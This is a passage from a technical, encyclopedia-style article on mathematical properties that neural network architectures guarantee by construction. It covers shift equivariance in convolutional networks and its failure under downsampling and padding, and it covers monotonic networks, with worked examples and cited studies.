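# Mathematical properties that neural network architectures guarantee by construction

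## What it means for an architecture to guarantee a property

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A designer chooses the function's form, and training then sets the constants so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Most of the network's behavior depends on how training went, but a few properties depend only on the form and hold whatever constants training produces. In one kind of network, shifting the input image shifts the resulting pattern of numbers without otherwise changing it. In another, raising a chosen input never lowers the output. In models that generate text, the computation at one word cannot use later words. Engineers have built such guarantees into networks since about 1980 because a proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to test.

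### Networks, weights and training

A neuron, the smallest part of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of neurons that work side by side, and a network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The term "weights" usually includes the biases, and so covers all the adjustable numbers. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) gives a formula for counting them, by which a network with three inputs, two inner layers of four and five neurons, and a single output has 47 weights, compared with billions in large language models.

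Training starts from weights that are more or less random. A program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats the process with more examples. Francobaldi (2026), in *SMILE*, a doctoral thesis on making networks obey stated requirements, stresses that this procedure need not find the best weights, and that even the best weights would come with only statistical assurance, limited to the kinds of inputs the examples cover.

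An architecture specifies a network's neurons, the connections between them and their activation functions, but not the values of the weights. Its hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can compute as the weights vary. For the formula y = wx + b, with weights w and b, this is the set of all non-vertical straight lines. The class is much larger for a network of ReLU neurons. With enough neurons, it contains a close approximation to any continuous function on a bounded region. Training can only select a function from the architecture's hypothesis class.

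### The definition and its two quantifiers

A network has a property by construction if its architecture ensures the property for every input and every setting of its weights. Every function in the hypothesis class therefore has the property, regardless of which one training selects. The property holds even for the random initial weights and for the weights left by a failed training run.

*ENFORCE* (Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, 2025) mentions a simple example, a network that ends in a sigmoid function. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a number between 0 and 1, so no choice of weights can make the network output 1.3.

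Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, take on a harder case and write out both quantifiers. They want a neural controller, meaning a network that reads the state of a machine and returns a command, to issue only commands from a safe set P(x), which depends on the state x. The problem is to find an architecture ξ such that

ξ(x; θ) ∈ P(x) for all x in X and all θ in Θ,

where θ stands for the weights, Θ for all the values they may take, and X for the inputs under consideration. The safe set consists of several pieces, each a region with flat sides. In their solution an ordinary network first proposes a command. A second network, a classifier, estimates how far the proposal lies from each piece. A final layer then moves the proposal to the nearest point of the piece with the smallest estimate, or leaves it alone if it was safe already.

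The proof is short. A piece may be empty for some states. When it is, the architecture overrides the classifier and sets that piece's distance to exactly 1, while every non-empty piece gets a value below 1. The final layer therefore never selects an empty piece, and moving a point to the nearest point of a non-empty piece puts it inside the safe set. The proof doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Chung and Kousik note that a badly trained classifier may hurt performance, since it can send the command to the wrong piece, but that the command will still be safe.

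For every x in X, at least one piece must be non-empty. If no command is safe in some state, no architecture can return a safe one. "For every input" therefore means every input in some stated set, and how a paper states that set is worth checking.

The definition also excludes some methods that come close to guaranteeing a property. ENFORCE corrects a network's output so that it satisfies given equations. The correction is exact when the equations are linear in the output. When they are nonlinear, ENFORCE approximates the correction iteratively, and Lastruccio and Schweidtmann prove only that it gets within a chosen tolerance if the network's initial guess is accurate enough, which depends on the weights. The nonlinear case is therefore not a property by construction in the strict sense, though it may be useful. Chung and Kousik make the same complaint about earlier networks labeled "safe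 by construction", which rely on iterative corrections and can still produce violations.

### Three routes to a property, on one straight line

Two other common approaches are to penalise violations of the property during training, or to train first and check the result afterwards. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the approaches differ.

Suppose we fit a line y = wx + b to two noisy measurements, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and we know from the physics that the slope must not be negative. The loss is the summed squared error, (b − 1)² + (w + b)². For any slope w, the best intercept is b = (1 − w)/2, which gives a loss of (1 + w)²/2. Without a constraint, the best slope is therefore w = −1. The resulting line passes through both points and has zero loss, but its slope is negative.

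A soft penalty is a term in the loss that discourages violations without excluding them. For example, adding 10w² when w is negative makes the loss there (1 + w)²/2 + 10w². Its derivative is 1 + 21w, so the minimum is at w = −1/21, or about −0.048. This is much closer to zero than the unpenalized minimum of w = −1, but still negative. With a coefficient of λ instead of 10, the minimum is at w = −1/(1 + 2λ), which is negative for every finite λ. This happens because at w = 0 the squared error still falls as w decreases, while the penalty's slope is zero.

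(A penalty with a kink in it, λ|w| for negative w, does land exactly on w = 0 here, once λ is at least 1. But move the first point up to (0, 50) and λ has to be at least 50. Whether the penalty is strong enough depends on the data.)

The same weakness appears at full scale. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), a paper on control, adds that the size of the remaining violations depends on penalty weights and arbitrary choices of scale, so it has no clear physical interpretation. Still, Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, who want to replace penalties with something firmer, concede that penalties work well in practice and remain dominant in scientific machine learning. A penalty places no restriction on how complicated the requirement may be, which is an advantage over every architecture discussed so far.

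Verification checks a network after training, without changing how it is trained. For the line, inspecting w is enough, and both −1 and −1/21 fail. A real network has no single number to inspect. Francobaldi writes a property as an implication, "whenever the inputs satisfy Q, the outputs satisfy R", and a verifier searches for inputs that satisfy Q but produce outputs that violate R. If a search that provably covers every case finds none, the property is proven for that network. The search is computationally hard, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. The proof also applies to only one setting of the weights, so a network retrained on new data has to be verified again.

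Some methods combine the two. Francobaldi's own framework, which handles one class of properties, alternates training steps with a search for counterexamples and adjusts the weights just enough to remove any it finds. When the search finds no more, the guarantee for the final weights is as strong as any other, but the network did not have it during training.

Guaranteeing the property by construction means changing the formula so that the slope is w = e^a and training adjusts a. Since e^a is positive for every a, the hypothesis class contains only rising lines, and no data can produce a falling one. On the two points above, the loss is (1 + e^a)²/2, which shrinks as a decreases, so training keeps pushing a down. The slope approaches 0, the line approaches a height of 1/2, and the loss approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, because e^a is never zero and the flat line is therefore outside the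 class. Writing w = a² would include the flat line, but the derivative of the loss with respect to a would be zero at a = 0 whatever the data, so a training run that reached a = 0 would stay there.

The guarantee can therefore make the fit worse. The unconstrained line reached a loss of 0, while no rising line can get below 1/2 on these points. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the requirement is true. If the measurements were right and the physics wrong, the architecture cannot represent the correct line. Francobaldi contrasts two cases from practice. The remaining life of a machine can only go down with time, so a network with this property built in agrees with its data and may well predict better, especially where data are scarce. In a model that screens job applicants, however, a fairness requirement conflicts with the biased decisions in the training data, so the measured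 accuracy drops, as the designers should expect.

### From one layer to a whole network

Proving a property for all of a network's layers at once is usually too hard, so proofs usually rely on a composition principle. If each layer has the property, and composing two functions that have it always gives a function that has it, then the whole network has it.

With the weights written out, as Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, writes them, a layer f with weights θ₁ followed by a layer g with weights θ₂ computes

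h(θ₁, θ₂, x) = g(θ₂, f(θ₁, x)).

Suppose composition preserves a property. If f has the property for every θ₁ and g has it for every θ₂, then their composition h has it for every pair (θ₁, θ₂). The same argument applies to each added layer, so it holds at any depth. For example, composing two lines with slopes e^a and e^c gives a line with slope e^a · e^c, which is also positive. Similarly, weighted sums and ReLU are continuous, and compositions of continuous functions are continuous, so every ReLU network is continuous, whether or not its designer intended it.

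Some guarantees of this kind are unwanted. Ye points out that if a network's activation functions are affine (a multiplication plus a constant), the whole network is affine too, however many layers it has, and can compute very little. This is why networks use activation functions like ReLU.

The second condition in the principle needs its own proof because many properties are not preserved by composition. Convexity is one example. For a function of one variable, it means roughly that the graph never bends downwards. Both x² − 1 and y² are convex, but substituting the first into the second gives (x² − 1)², whose W-shaped graph bends downwards in the middle.

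A property that concerns only the range of the outputs is easier to guarantee, because the last layer can enforce it alone, as the sigmoid does. Such a layer can even be added to a network that is already trained. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that corrections made after training may lead to suboptimal results. The weights were learned without taking the correction into account. *CAffNet* instead trains its constraint layer together with the rest of the network, and proves that the combination remains a universal approximator, meaning that it can come as close as desired to any function of a stated kind.

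In all these cases, the guarantee comes from an operation that training cannot change, whether the exponential, the sigmoid, or the move to the nearest safe point. Sargsyan's own networks, for example, turn a string of symbols into a path by drawing one segment for each symbol and joining the segments end to end. The joining contains no weights, so the path for a long string is always the paths for its parts joined end to end, whatever the string's length and even if the network draws the segments badly.

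### Properties stated in terms of meaning

The requirements so far concern numbers, such as a slope, a range, or a region with flat sides. A semantic property is stated in terms of what the inputs and outputs mean, such as "the chat model refuses harmful requests" or "the classifier answers 'dog' whenever the picture shows a dog". A rough test is to strip the inputs and outputs of their names, so that only numbers remain. One can still ask whether the output ever falls when the third input rises, but not whether the picture shows a dog.

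Some requirements that sound as if they concern what a network's outputs mean only constrain how the outputs relate to each other. Francobaldi lists one such property, which he illustrates with the remark that a dog is also an animal. As a formula, it requires that the output labelled "dog" never exceed the output labelled "animal". An architecture can easily guarantee this, for instance by computing the "animal" output as the larger of the "dog" output and another number. Whether either output has anything to do with dogs still depends on training. The network may answer "neither" to every photograph of a dog, or "dog and animal" to a photograph of a teapot, without violating the guarantee.

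A property holds by construction if it holds for every input and every setting of the weights. This definition does not limit what the property may be about, so it allows semantic properties. The formula about dogs and animals does not show whether any architecture can guarantee one.

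## Convolution and shifted images, from 1980

In the 1970s, most optical character readers first had to move each character to a standard position, and noise or distortion made this step unreliable. Kunihiko Fukushima, of the Japanese broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, had built a neural network that treated the same shape in two places as two different shapes. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) proposed a successor that would recognize a shape wherever it appeared.

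The neocognitron arranges its neurons in planes. The neurons in a plane all have the same weights, but each reads a different small patch of the previous layer. Training makes every weight change to all the neurons in a plane at once. In the first layer, the patches were 5 × 5 and the planes 16 × 16, so each plane needed 25 weights on the image instead of the 6,400 that 256 independent neurons would have needed. If a neuron responds to a corner and the corner moves, a neighbor with identical weights responds instead. A second type of neuron responds strongly whenever at least one neuron in its own patch of the plane does, so it is less sensitive to small movements.

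*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces modern image networks back to this design through the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. LeCun's later LeNet (1998) and most of the image classifiers that followed kept the shared weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position.

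### Equivariance, invariance and a short proof

A function is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in a fixed, corresponding way. It is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. A network that outlines the cat in a photograph should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline should move with the cat. A network that only labels the photograph "cat" should be invariant. If S shifts everything by one position, the two conditions are

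f(Sx) = S f(x) (equivariance) and f(Sx) = f(x) (invariance), for every x.

For the proof, take a one-dimensional image, a row of numbers x[t], and join its ends so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. This is a circular shift, with (Sx)[t] = x[t − 1]. A convolution with filter w computes

y[t] = Σⱼ w[j] x[t − j].

Shifting the image by one position replaces x[t − j] with x[t − j − 1], so the output at t becomes Σⱼ w[j] x[(t − 1) − j] = y[t − 1], which is the original output shifted by one position. This derivation does not depend on the values of w, so the result holds for any weights, and repeating it covers a shift by any whole number of positions.

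A bias and a ReLU act the same way at every position, so they are equivariant too. If f and g are both equivariant, so is their composition, because g(f(Sx)) = g(S f(x)) = S g(f(x)). Many modern classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each plane of numbers with its average. An average does not depend on the order of the numbers, so the final output is invariant.

This reasoning made it natural to assume that convolutional classifiers as a whole were shift-invariant. Fukushima had already reported that the response of his last layer was "not affected by the pattern's position at all", but he based this on computer simulations in which he showed the network five digits 20 times each. He also spaced the neurons more widely in deeper layers, which the proof doesn't account for. As a result, the network's planes shrank from 16 × 16 neurons to 10 × 10, then 8 × 8, 6 × 6 and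 2 × 2, and finally to a single neuron.

### What downsampling does

Later networks also shrink their planes to save memory and computation. They downsample, keeping only the values on a coarser grid, whose spacing is called the stride. With a stride of 2, a layer keeps every second entry in each direction.

Keeping every second entry of (1, 0, 0, 0), starting with the first, gives (1, 0). Shifting the input by one gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and the same operation gives (0, 0). No shift turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), so equivariance fails, and pooling afterwards can't restore it because the averages also differ. Shifting the input by two gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and the output (0, 1), which is a shifted copy of (1, 0). Equivariance holds only for even shifts. A second layer with stride 2 reduces that to multiples of four, and a third to multiples of eight. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2,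 a widely used classifier, at 60, so the exact guarantee covers one in 3,600 of the possible two-dimensional shifts.

Signal-processing researchers had known for decades that subsampling can break translation invariance. Eero Simoncelli and colleagues wrote in 1992, in a passage that Azulay and Weiss quote, that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling". The cause is aliasing. A grid can record a pattern faithfully only if it samples at more than twice the pattern's highest frequency, and any finer detail appears in the samples as a false, coarser pattern. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films.

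To find out how much this matters in practice, Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They shifted or enlarged each picture by one pixel in one of four ways: moving the window that cropped it from a larger photograph, moving a shrunken picture on a black background, doing the same with the background filled in, or enlarging the shrunken picture. People cannot see the difference, but the networks' top answer changed in up to 30% of cases. The rate depended heavily on the method. For three of the networks, it was 6 to 7% with the shifted window and 18 to 20% with the black background.

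Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that shrunken pictures on black backgrounds are unlike anything in the training data, and they make this part of their explanation. Training had included randomly shifted pictures, and the networks had learned to be stable on pictures like those, but not in general. When the embedded picture was close to its usual size, the answer changed about 10% of the time, and when it was less than half that size, about 30%. Azulay and Weiss also trained a small network with no downsampling. It was perfectly invariant, even on picture sizes absent from its training, and about as accurate as its counterpart with downsampling, but they thought this approach would require too much computation for large images.

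Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measured where a network loses shift equivariance. He fed shifted images to VGG, a classifier with five downsampling steps, and checked at each layer whether the feature maps shifted correspondingly. They did so perfectly up to the first downsampling step. After that step, they did so perfectly only when the image shifted by a multiple of two pixels, and each further step doubled the required multiple.

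### What the border gives away

The proof also assumed that the image has no edges because its opposite sides are joined. Most networks instead surround the image with zeros, and Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that these zeros alone can reveal where an object is.

A filter that copies each entry one place to the left turns (0, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 1, 0), but it turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 0), because the layer discards the copy of the 1 that lands outside the image. The largest output is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with one layer and a single 5 × 5 filter to report whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. The network was right every time, even though the patch was identical in both cases and a shift-invariant network could only have guessed.

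Each further layer carries the effect inwards from the edges. ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers, could still tell the two positions apart when a black frame 128 pixels wide separated them from the border. In an image of the usual size, 224 × 224, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the border, so an effect with this reach would cover the whole image.

A network can learn to use such a cue instead of the intended one. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks to report whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one, and always put one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement and 8.4% when they swapped top and bottom. Circular padding, which joins the ends as in the proof, gave 73.7% on both tests. This may be lower than 99.8% because wrapping the image round introduces false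 neighbors. They prefer to pad the image enough that every weight in the filter is applied to every pixel. This gave 89.7% on both tests, but made a 50-layer network 15% slower to train. It also does not correct for the effects of stride. The 50-layer network still downsamples, and its answers were consistent under shifts only 91.4% of the time, up from 90.2%. Kayhan and van Gemert add that position is sometimes real evidence, since the sky tends to be at the top of an image.

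Exact guarantees concern circular shifts rather than camera movement because a classifier exactly invariant to panning would have to give all images the same answer. At each step of a pan, one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new one, which could contain anything, enters. After as many steps as the image has columns, any other image may have replaced the first, and the classifier's answer would still be the same.

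### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Designers had mostly stopped blurring because max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, gave better accuracy than averaging. Zhang noticed that blurring and max pooling can be combined. Max pooling with stride 2 takes the maximum at every position and then discards every second result, so a blur can be applied between the two steps.

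His example is the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Max pooling over pairs gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but after a shift of one it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding a blur that averages each value with its neighbors in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1 changes these results to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). The blurred results are closer to each other, and both sum to 3, whereas the originals sum to 2 and 4.

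When VGG was trained on small images without shifted examples, the blur raised the rate at which it gave two shifted copies of an image the same label from 88.1% to as much as 98.1%. On ImageNet, the blur raised the consistency of the 50-layer ResNet by as much as 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

Blurring does not guarantee invariance, however, because the next ReLU can make equal totals unequal. Azulay and Weiss blur a single spike and its shifted copy with a wider filter and then downsample, which leaves (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), both adding up to 8. A neuron with a bias of −5 and a ReLU turns them into (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose totals differ. (Their table has a 6 instead of the 1 in the last result, which doesn't affect the argument.) With another bias the totals might have agreed,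 so invariance depends on the weights. In a later version of their paper, they tested Zhang's networks on shrunken pictures and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

### Letting the image choose the grid

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) changes the sampling grid and leaves the signal unaltered. In one dimension, a stride of 2 can keep either the even positions or the odd ones, and shifting the signal by one only swaps the contents of these two grids. The paper's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes the sum of squares on each grid and keeps the grid with the larger sum. For (1, 0, 0, 0), the grids contain (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the method keeps (1, 0). For (0, 1, 0, 0), they contain (0, 0) and (1, 0), and it again keeps (1, 0). An image has four grids, but the rule is the same.

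The two results are identical up to a shift, and they remain so after a ReLU. With circular padding and global average pooling, the classifier is exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels. Chaman and Dokmanić measured 100% consistency on ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for the same network with ordinary downsampling, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On a smaller data set, they found 100% consistency even before training, as expected, since the property does not depend on the weights.

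The guarantee covers every input without a tie between grids. The signal (3, 5, 4, 0) has (3, 4) on its even grid and (5, 0) on its odd one, and both have a sum of squares of 25. If the rule settles ties in favor of the even grid, it returns (3, 4). After a shift by one, the signal is (0, 3, 5, 4) and the rule returns (0, 5), which has a different total. Ties have probability zero for images drawn from a continuous distribution, but real pixel values and computer arithmetic are not continuous. Chaman and Dokmanić tested two variants of the network that also blur, and traced inconsistent answers to ties in 2 of the 50,000 test images for one variant and 10 for the other.

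With zero padding and shifts made by cropping, consistency on the smaller data set dropped to between 92.5% and 96.3%, depending on the network and the blur. In most cases this was still higher than with blurring alone.

*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) refines the method by letting training adjust the rule that selects the grid, while keeping the guarantee. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) refines it for networks whose output is an image. When the input moves, how far the output moves depends on which grid the rule selected. In the example above, the input moved by one and the output did not move, but for other inputs it would. The network therefore has to account for the selected grid when it enlarges the result again.

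### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

Objects in an image can move by a fraction of a pixel. To define a half-pixel shift, one takes the unique smooth curve that passes through the samples and contains no frequency too high for the grid to represent, moves it by half a pixel, and samples it again.

This became important for image generators. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to eliminate texture sticking, in which fine detail such as a beard stays fixed to the screen while the face beneath it moves. They traced it to position information that entered through borders, added noise and position signals, and aliasing, which the layers could amplify even when it was very slight.

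Their generator, StyleGAN3, treats every internal plane as samples of such a curve. Convolution adds no new frequencies, but a ReLU puts kinks in the curve, and a kink contains arbitrarily high frequencies. The layer therefore interpolates the values onto a finer grid, applies the activation there, filters out frequencies too high for the original grid, and returns to that grid. The planes also have a 10-pixel margin, according to *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022), because the theory assumes an image without edges. The new generator matched its predecessor's image quality with slightly more computation.

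The equivariance is very close but not exact, because a kink contains some frequencies too high for even the finer grid. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, therefore reports StyleGAN3's equivariance as a measured score for each data set. Polynomial activations would make the equivariance exact. For example, squaring a curve at most doubles its highest frequency, so a grid twice as fine can represent the result exactly.

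In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) applied these ideas to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and exchange information between them through a step called attention. Standard attention is not equivariant to fractional shifts. Michaeli and Soudry used a variant that multiplies two channels (planes of numbers) position by position and adds the products. They prove that this sum stays the same when both channels shift together, even by a fractional amount. The layer uses these sums as coefficients for mixing channels that have all shifted equally, so its output shifts with them.

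They tried polynomial activations as well, but accuracy fell so much that they went back to GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and gave up exactness. On ImageNet they compared three versions of one transformer under circular shifts:

| Version | Accuracy | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
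| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The version with a proven guarantee is perfect on whole-pixel shifts, which the guarantee covers, but loses six points on half-pixel shifts. The alias-free version is almost as good on whole-pixel shifts and much better on fractional ones, but it takes seven times as long to train as the unmodified network. Michaeli and Soudry also simulated a moving camera by cropping images, and let an adversary choose the worst shift of up to six pixels. The alias-free version again did better than the other two, although none of the three has a guarantee for these shifts.

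## Monotonic networks, from 1993

Shift equivariance determines how a network's output changes when the input image shifts. Monotonicity is a weaker constraint that fixes only the direction in which the output may change when an input increases, not the amount. A bank might want a credit model to be monotonic in income, so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, even if the training data have the opposite trend.

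A function f is monotone in its first input if, for any fixed values of the others,

a ≤ b implies f(a, x₂, …, xₙ) ≤ f(b, x₂, …, xₙ).

A network is monotone in some or all of its inputs if raising any one of those inputs, with the rest held fixed, never lowers the output. Raising several of them together cannot lower the output either, since one can raise them one at a time. If the output should fall as an input rises, the designer reverses that input's sign.

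### Non-negative weights

A network is monotone in all its inputs if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions are non-decreasing. Archer and Wang used this idea in 1993 to sort cases into two groups. When an input to a layer rises, its product with a non-negative weight cannot fall, so the weighted sum cannot fall either. The bias is constant, so it can have either sign. A non-decreasing activation, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, then keeps the layer's output from falling. The whole network is therefore non-decreasing, because it is a composition of non-decreasing layers. If the network only has to be monotone in some inputs, the first-layer weights on the other inputs can have any sign, but all other weights must still be non-negative.

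Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 5), y = 2h₁ + h₂.

At (1, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y = 2. Raising x₁ to 2 makes both neurons equal 2, so y = 6. Raising x₂ to 2 instead gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, so y is again 6. The slope in x₁ is 0, 2, 3 or 5, depending on which neurons are active, and never negative. Changing the last formula to y = 2h₁ − h₂ makes one weight negative and breaks monotonicity, because the output then falls from 2 at (2, 1) to 2 · 3 − 5 = 1 at (3, 1).

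Ordinary training would soon produce negative weights. The designer therefore lets training adjust an unrestricted number v and computes the weight from it, for example as w = |v| or as the softplus, w = log(1 + e^v). For v = −3, 0 and 3, the softplus gives weights of about 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05. Like the slope e^a in the straight-line example, the softplus never reaches zero. The absolute value can, but a training step meant to shrink the weight can enlarge it, as when v moves from 0.2 to −0.3 and the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Neither formula can give a negative weight, so the network is monotone throughout training.

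### The cost with ReLU

In the example above, when x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the output goes from 0 to 2, 6 and 11, in growing increments of 2, 4 and 5. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that ReLU networks with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, however deep they are. They therefore cannot represent diminishing returns, such as a score that rises quickly with the first years of experience and then levels off.

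Convexity does not survive composition in general, as (x² − 1)² showed, but it does if the outer function is also non-decreasing. Let m be the midpoint of p and q. If f is convex, f(m) is at most the average of f(p) and f(q). A non-decreasing g preserves this order, and if g is convex too,

g(f(m)) ≤ g((f(p) + f(q))/2) ≤ (g(f(p)) + g(f(q)))/2.

The first step fails for g(y) = y², which decreases when y is negative.

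Sigmoids are not convex, so they avoid this restriction. But their outputs are bounded, so the network's output is also bounded and cannot continue a trend beyond the data. The sigmoid is also nearly flat away from its middle, which slows training. Sartor and colleagues add that non-negative weights make this worse, because poorly chosen initial weights can put the neurons on the flat parts from the start.

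### Minima, maxima and depth

In 1998, Joseph Sill proposed the min-max network. It computes weighted sums with positive weights, divides them into groups, takes the maximum in each group, and outputs the smallest of these maxima. Maxima and minima of non-decreasing functions are non-decreasing, so the network is monotone. The minimum also lets the graph bend downwards, as in min(x, 1), which rises to 1 and then levels off.

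Min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotone function f on a bounded region. The proof uses a fine grid over the region, with one group for each grid point p. The group contains the constant f(p) and one very steep sum for each input, so its maximum is f(p) until some input exceeds its value at p, and then rises steeply. At a grid point x, the smallest maximum is f(x), because the group for x gives f(x), groups for points above x give at least that much, and the steep sums make all the others larger. Any other point lies in a grid cell. Since f and the network are both monotone and agree at the grid points, both stay between the values of f at the cell's lowest and highest corners, which are close together on a fine grid.

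The drawback is that a single weighted sum determines the output for any given input, so each training example adjusts only that sum. Researchers still use the idea. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) shows how to build an analog circuit that computes a smooth version of a min-max network, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a related architecture, the Max-Monotone Network.

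Daniels and Velikova (2010) went back to ordinary layers with non-negative weights and studied how many of them are necessary. One hidden layer is too few, as the function min(x₁, x₂) shows. It is 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), a hidden neuron's weighted sum there is the average of its sums at those two points. Its output at (1, 1) therefore cannot exceed the larger of its outputs at the two points. Adding up all the neurons gives, for any network f with one hidden layer,

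f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) ≤ [f(2, 0) − f(0, 0)] + [f(0, 2) − f(0, 0)].

For min(x₁, x₂), the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. So the network's error is at least 1/6 at one of the four points, no matter how many neurons it has or which non-decreasing activation they use.

Daniels and Velikova used more layers to obtain universal approximation with threshold activations, which jump from 0 to 1. Sartor and colleagues give the condition as more hidden layers than inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman showed in 2022 that four layers are enough for any number of inputs. But a threshold is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope doesn't show which way to change the weights during training, and practical networks used sigmoids instead.

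### Lookup tables and integrals

Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, contain small lookup tables. For two inputs between 0 and 1, a table stores the output at the four corners of a square, θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁, and interpolates between them. Its slope in x₁ is

(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁),

so the table is monotone in x₁ exactly when neither difference is negative. Training has to respect these inequalities, for instance by moving the stored values back to the nearest permitted ones after each step. A table is not limited to convex functions. The corner values 0, 1, 1, 1 give x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which levels off along the diagonal. But a table for n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, over a million for 20 inputs, so a deep lattice network uses many tables that each read only a few inputs, and joins them with other monotone layers.

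Wehenkel and Louppe (2019) put no restriction on the weights at all. They take an ordinary network g, make its output positive with a suitable last activation, and integrate it:

f(x) = c + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt.

Since g is the slope of f and is positive, f always rises, and it can bend either way because g may rise or fall. Both g and c may also depend on other inputs, in which f need not be monotone. Each integral handles only one monotone input, though. The proof also covers only the exact integral, which a computer has to estimate from the values of g at a limited number of points. For example, if g(t) = e^(−t), the exact integral is 1 − e^(−x), which always rises, but estimating it from the midpoint alone gives x · e^(−x/2), which falls from 0.74 at x = 2 to 0.54 at x = 4. Using many points makes the error small but does not restore the strict guarantee.

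### Activations that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) kept the non-negative weights but used different activations within each layer. The point reflection of an activation σ is σ′(x) = −σ(−x). For the ReLU this is min(x, 0), which rises to zero and then stays flat. Their layers divide the neurons among an activation like the ReLU, its reflection and a bounded activation, in proportions the designer chooses beforehand. Their proof of universal approximation relied on the bounded neurons alone and required more layers as the number of inputs grew, but a few layers worked well in their experiments.

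Sartor and colleagues explained this in terms of saturation. An activation saturates on the left if it approaches a finite value as its input goes to −∞, and on the right if it does so as its input goes to +∞. The ReLU saturates on the left, its reflection on the right, and the sigmoid on both sides. They proved that a network with non-negative weights, three hidden layers and an output layer can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points, provided that its activations are non-decreasing and saturate on alternating sides from one hidden layer to the next (either left, right, left or right, left, right). Combined with the grid argument, this gives universal approximation of continuous monotone functions on a bounded region.

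The proof sorts the points by their target values, which we can assume are all different. Each neuron in the first hidden layer separates a point from one with a lower target. The second layer combines these neurons to mark out, for each point, a region that contains it but no later point. A neuron in the third layer is active only outside the regions of all the points before point i, so it is active at point i and every later point, but at no earlier one. The output layer gives this neuron a weight proportional to the increase in the target from point i − 1 to point i. That increase is never negative, and adding up the increases reproduces every target as closely as desired if the weights in the earlier layers are large enough.

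If all the weights are zero or negative instead, each layer reverses the direction of change, so a network with an even number of layers is still monotone. Two such layers with σ between them are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights and σ′ between them. Four layers with non-positive weights and the ReLU throughout therefore meet the theorem's conditions, although the same network with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions. This works for any non-decreasing activation that saturates on at least one side. It is an open question whether it also works for the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs and so saturates on neither side.

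Such a network can still be hard to train. If its biases start at zero and its inputs are positive, the first layer outputs nothing but zeros. In the version that Sartor and colleagues recommend, the weights can have either sign, and a layer computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

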